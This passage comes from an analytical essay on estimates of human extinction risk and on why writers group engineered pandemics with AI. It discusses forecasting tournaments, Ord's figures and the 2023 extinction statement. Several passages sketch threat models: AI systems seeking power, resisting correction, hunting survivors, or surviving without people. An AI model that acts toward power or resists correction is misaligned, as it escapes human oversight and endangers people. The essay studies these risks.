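Superforecasters outscored experts at predicting others' opinions, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Many of them already knew one another's views from earlier forecasting work, so the score may partly measure familiarity. Their higher score would be a reason to prefer low estimates if people who predict others' opinions well also predict distant events well, but nobody knows whether they do.

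By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. These results weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over experts on AI, but they do not show that either group's estimate of extinction risk is too low, because faster progress would not necessarily cause extinction.

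Breaking a forecast into steps makes the reasoning easier to examine. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Hadshar lists his four steps. He gave a 65% chance that developers could build suitable systems, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build, and 65% that some systems would then seek power on this scale:

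0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

His estimate for existential catastrophe by the same date was 5%. A critic can dispute one step instead of the whole forecast, but small errors in each step multiply. The result would be 6% if every step were 50%, and 41% if every step were 80%.

### Ord's figure for engineered pandemics

In 2023, Thorstad, who also argued against the singularity hypothesis, criticised Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics as too high. The history of laboratory leaks and weapons programmes gives this criticism some support, so a high estimate depends mainly on what future technology might make possible.

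Ord's figure covers existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone, and runs to 2120. But for his estimate and the superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction both to be right, more than 99% of existential catastrophes would have to leave at least 5,000 people alive.

A common defence of Ord is that he never claimed precision. He wrote that his figures were meant to show the right order of magnitude, which for 1 in 30 might mean anything from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The tournament's biological experts estimated 1%, at the bottom of that range, and the superforecasters' estimate was a hundred times lower. The defence is a good answer to someone who asks why Ord chose 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 40, but not to Thorstad if the order of magnitude is itself wrong.

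The disagreement also affects which risks seem most urgent. Ord considered engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

People who disagree about probabilities can still agree on priorities. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill 10% of humanity, possibly because they believed work on AI risk was underfunded.

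## Why pandemics and an intelligence explosion are grouped together

Writers on human extinction have discussed disease and intelligent machines together for more than 25 years, but their reasons have changed. Early writers thought the two dangers worked in a similar way. Later ones grouped them because either could cause extinction, or because they wanted governments to take both seriously.

### From self-replication to emerging technology

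The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because each could produce things that copy themselves. He pointed out that one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought computers might be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030.

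Joy contrasted these technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Governments had developed most of those weapons, which usually took large facilities or rare materials to make. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and he feared that knowledge alone would soon be enough for a small group, or even one person, to cause mass destruction.

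Bill Joy's examples are less alike than his argument suggests. Both involve replication, but only the first resembles an epidemic. For genetic engineering, he recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist releases a disease to avenge the murder of his family. For robotics, he quoted the engineer Hans Moravec, who expected robot-run industries to push the price of energy and space beyond people's reach, an outcome close to what Kulveit and colleagues later called absolute disempowerment.

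Bostrom grouped the dangers by outcome. His 2002 list covers anything that might suddenly end intelligent life, so it also includes asteroids. He ranked nuclear war above both superintelligence and engineered disease. He also argued that existential risks were new, unlike the familiar dangers that people had learned to handle by trial and error. He counted influenza, smallpox and plague among the familiar dangers, so this argument separates natural disease from AI.

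In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Like Joy, he worried that technology was giving small groups the power to do enormous harm, through mistakes as well as terrorism. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited, has chapters on pandemics and AI in its part on unintended consequences. It covers biological weapons and nuclear war in a separate part on hostile acts.

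Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, with biotechnology and AI among its main subjects. In *The Precipice*, Ord grouped pandemics and AI in a chapter on future risks, after a chapter on nuclear weapons and climate change. He thought technology still in development could make both dangers much worse.

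### The 2023 statement

The best-known statement to group AI with pandemics is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. In *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers say they kept it short to open up discussion and to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

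The statement followed similar public warnings, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* traces back to Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers in 2014. Two months before the statement, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments.

The statement compares the risks only as priorities, so people could sign it without believing that AI would spread like a disease or that it was as likely as a pandemic to kill everyone. It also refers specifically to the risk of extinction from AI, but to pandemics and nuclear war in general, so someone who thought that no pandemic could cause extinction could still have signed.

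Headlines soon turned the comparison of priority into one of size. The organisers' announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), has the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Engadget made a similar change in *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. Both headlines left out pandemics.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave a different reason for each comparison. He said in the press release that few people had worried about pandemics before Covid-19, and that he wanted institutions in place before AI caught the world off guard in the same way. He cited nuclear war as a danger that countries had successfully worked together to reduce. Bova (2023) reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks also listed biological weapons made with AI among the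 possible dangers. In that case, AI would be a cause of pandemics rather than a danger that resembles them.

### Five proposed similarities

The table tests five features that might justify the pairing, with nuclear war for comparison.

| Feature | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself and spreads | Yes | Yes | Partly, because each copy needs a suitable computer | No |
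| Can reach scattered populations | Often | Yes, though isolation may still work | Only with power over the physical world | Not by blast, but partly through nuclear winter |
| Comes from fast-moving civilian research | No | Yes, except for secret weapons programmes | Yes | Mostly no |
| A small group or an accident could start it | Yes, through a chance infection | Yes | Partly, because the leading systems need huge resources | Only where a state already has the weapons |
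| Gives no chance to learn from a first failure | No | Only in the worst cases | Disputed | Only in the worst cases |

Natural pandemics don't fit the pattern well, because they don't come from research and people have learned from many earlier ones. Grouping pandemics with AI makes more sense if the pandemics are engineered.

**Copying and spreading.** The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes a more careful version of Joy's argument in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*. He lists 17 events that each killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade: eight famines, five epidemics and four wars. (His text says four epidemics and five wars.) A new technology caused none of them, so he asks which technologies share properties with past causes of disaster, rather than treating novelty alone as a sign of danger.

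One of the causes Steinhardt finds is a self-replicating organism to which its victims have not adapted. Another is a coordinated group of people who want land, resources or power. Engineered pathogens have the properties of the first. AI could have those of both, since it can copy itself and might learn to coordinate and seek power. Steinhardt compares nuclear weapons to natural disasters, because they do great damage without replicating.

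However, a virus copies itself using the cells of the people it infects, while an AI system needs computers. A program that doubled its copies every hour would have about a million after 20 hours, but only if it had access to a million machines able to run it. Joy thought software copying itself through a network could at worst disable the network, but he feared machines that could multiply in the physical world.

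Steinhardt also finds that non-human species often go extinct because of another species that they have had no time to adapt to and that does not depend on them to reproduce. About 79% of mammal species weighing over a tonne disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. He attributes the extinctions of that period mainly to human hunters, with climate change contributing. The hunters could eat other food when one kind of prey became scarce, so their numbers did not collapse.

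A virus that infects only humans could not survive human extinction, because it needs human hosts. Today's AI could not either, because it depends on people to run power stations and chip factories. But if machines took over that work, AI could survive without people, much as an invasive predator can survive after wiping out one of its prey species.

One reason to group pandemics with an intelligence explosion is that either could wipe out populations that live far apart. Blasts and local famines kill people in particular places, but a pathogen can travel with its hosts and an AI could search for survivors. Nuclear war differs from these threats in degree, since a nuclear winter would also ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting. An AI could not spread through ordinary human contact as a pathogen does, so it would need vehicles, weapons or human helpers to reach an isolated island.

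Both risks could come from civilian research. The biology that could make a pathogen more dangerous also produces vaccines, and the AI methods that could lead to an intelligence explosion can also cure diseases or write software. Bostrom mentions Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive for pest mice and accidentally made a much deadlier mouse virus, which did not affect humans. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, came from a secret military project, although the underlying physics also led to power stations.

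**Small groups and accidents.** Bill Joy's claim that knowledge alone would let small groups cause mass destruction is closer to true for biology than for AI, although a biological attacker also needs materials and practical skill. The most capable AI systems come from a few companies with enormous data centres. Like nuclear weapons, they take large facilities to build, and outsiders can find those facilities. But anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it cheaply, which isn't true of a nuclear weapon. A false alarm could start a nuclear war by accident, but only between states that had already built the weapons.

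Nobody can learn from human extinction, whatever causes it, so any lessons must come from smaller failures. Epidemics taught people about quarantine and vaccination, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do. People disagree about whether smaller AI failures will give useful warning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that failures in weak AI systems will not prepare people for a system that can resist correction, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn as they gradually adopt AI.

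Before the first atomic test, physicists had to calculate whether an explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because they could not find out by experiment. According to Joy, a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and the physicist Edward Teller later said he had ruled it out entirely. Nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

### Where the comparison breaks down

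A virus adapts by mutation and natural selection, without planning. When American Samoa closed its ports in 1918, the influenza virus could not look for another way in. An AI system with a goal could respond to a defence by trying something else, and it might anticipate the defence before people built it. A pathogen has this advantage only if people direct its use.

The evidence is also very different. By Steinhardt's count, events that killed at least 1% of humanity have occurred at a rate of about 2% a year since 1500. He found that events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent, so the chance of a disaster that kills 10% of humanity is

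0.2% a year × 25 years = 5% over 25 years

Only two events on Steinhardt's list were that deadly, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death. Two in more than 2,000 years is about half the rate he uses, and his death tolls, taken from Wikipedia, are higher than most of the estimates given earlier. Even so, the historical record gives a rough idea of the risk. He then adds another 10 percentage points for AI, but there is no similar record to check that figure against.

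The remedies for the two threats overlap only a little. Surveillance, vaccines, masks and isolation can limit a pandemic but would not correct an AI with the wrong goals, which is a separate research problem. Both fields can use independent testing, limits on who has access to dangerous capabilities, and agreements between countries. Such agreements are hard to reach. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which Joy describes, would have put nuclear weapons work under an international agency but failed amid distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union. An agreement on AI might be easier to verify than one on biology, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a small laboratory.

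The incentives also differ. Hardly anyone wants a pandemic, so preventing one means spending money and perhaps giving up some useful research. But the abilities that might make AI dangerous are largely the ones companies want to sell. Vermeer's case against halting AI development rests on the benefits of those abilities, and it has no equivalent for pandemics.

### Does AI borrow credibility from pandemics?

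Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to the comparison in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the statement appeared. They argued that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems. The world was still in a pandemic, and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, but extinction from AI did not seem urgent in the same way. Vermeer likewise describes pandemics and nuclear war as "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom".

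A speculative danger can look more certain when it is listed with proven ones, which is a fair complaint about the headlines. However, we know only that pandemics can kill millions of people, so the gap in certainty between them and AI is much smaller when the subject is extinction. Most of the forecasts described earlier put the chance of extinction from AI above that from either kind of pandemic, though nobody can check them.

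Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that a danger can deserve attention without being proven or even likely. The worse the possible outcome, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could cause human extinction.

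This limit depends on what counts as one flight, which Price does not specify. If each year of AI development counted as one flight, the limit for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 would be about 0.0008%, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would be almost 500 times higher. If each day counted as one flight, the limit would be about 0.28%, and the estimate would be only about a third higher.

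A common objection is that this principle would let any imagined disaster dominate policy if it were bad enough. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are not tiny, but that answers the objection only for people who trust those experts. The principle also does not determine how much money to spend or which measures would work. But if it is sound, it gives a reason to take AI seriously that does not depend on pandemics.

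### Does extinction distract from present harms?

Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this case and added that stories about all-powerful machines help technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replies in the article that people can care about both kinds of risk and that good regulation has to deal with both.

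*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on global AI policy, cites a House of Lords committee that considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated but could not rule out a catastrophe. The article itself argues that the focus on existential risk reflects the interests of rich countries and neglects people elsewhere who are already suffering.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the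 style of the *New York Times* so that differences in the writing would not affect the responses.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The "earlier study" is the first experiment for the top two rows and the second for the others.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
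| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If headlines about existential risk distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many comparisons they made. The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, the largest. People in every group of that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

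This is good evidence that such headlines do not make the public stop caring about present harms, at least right after reading them. It is much weaker evidence about governments and funders, which, unlike readers, have to divide a limited number of specialists between problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far in citing the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

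Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend that campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

### Effects on funding and policy

Price notes that in 2023 leaders discussed the risk of extinction from AI in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address. But the statement was not solely responsible for this attention. In a reply published the day it came out, Lazar and colleagues observed that Downing Street and a White House strategy document had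 already mentioned the danger.

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the government to assess several catastrophic risks together. RAND's assessment, published in 2024, covered AI, severe pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The foundation Open Philanthropy for years funded work on AI and biosecurity as the two main parts of a single programme on global catastrophic risks.

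It is hard to say whether the grouping increased total funding or attention. Covid-19 would have drawn governments to pandemic preparedness anyway, and ChatGPT would have drawn them to AI. A shared budget can also make the two causes compete for money.

The direct link between the two dangers has had clearer effects than the analogy between them. AI companies now test whether their models could help people make biological weapons, and some restrict access to models because of the results. They would have reason to do this even if AI and pandemics had nothing else in common.
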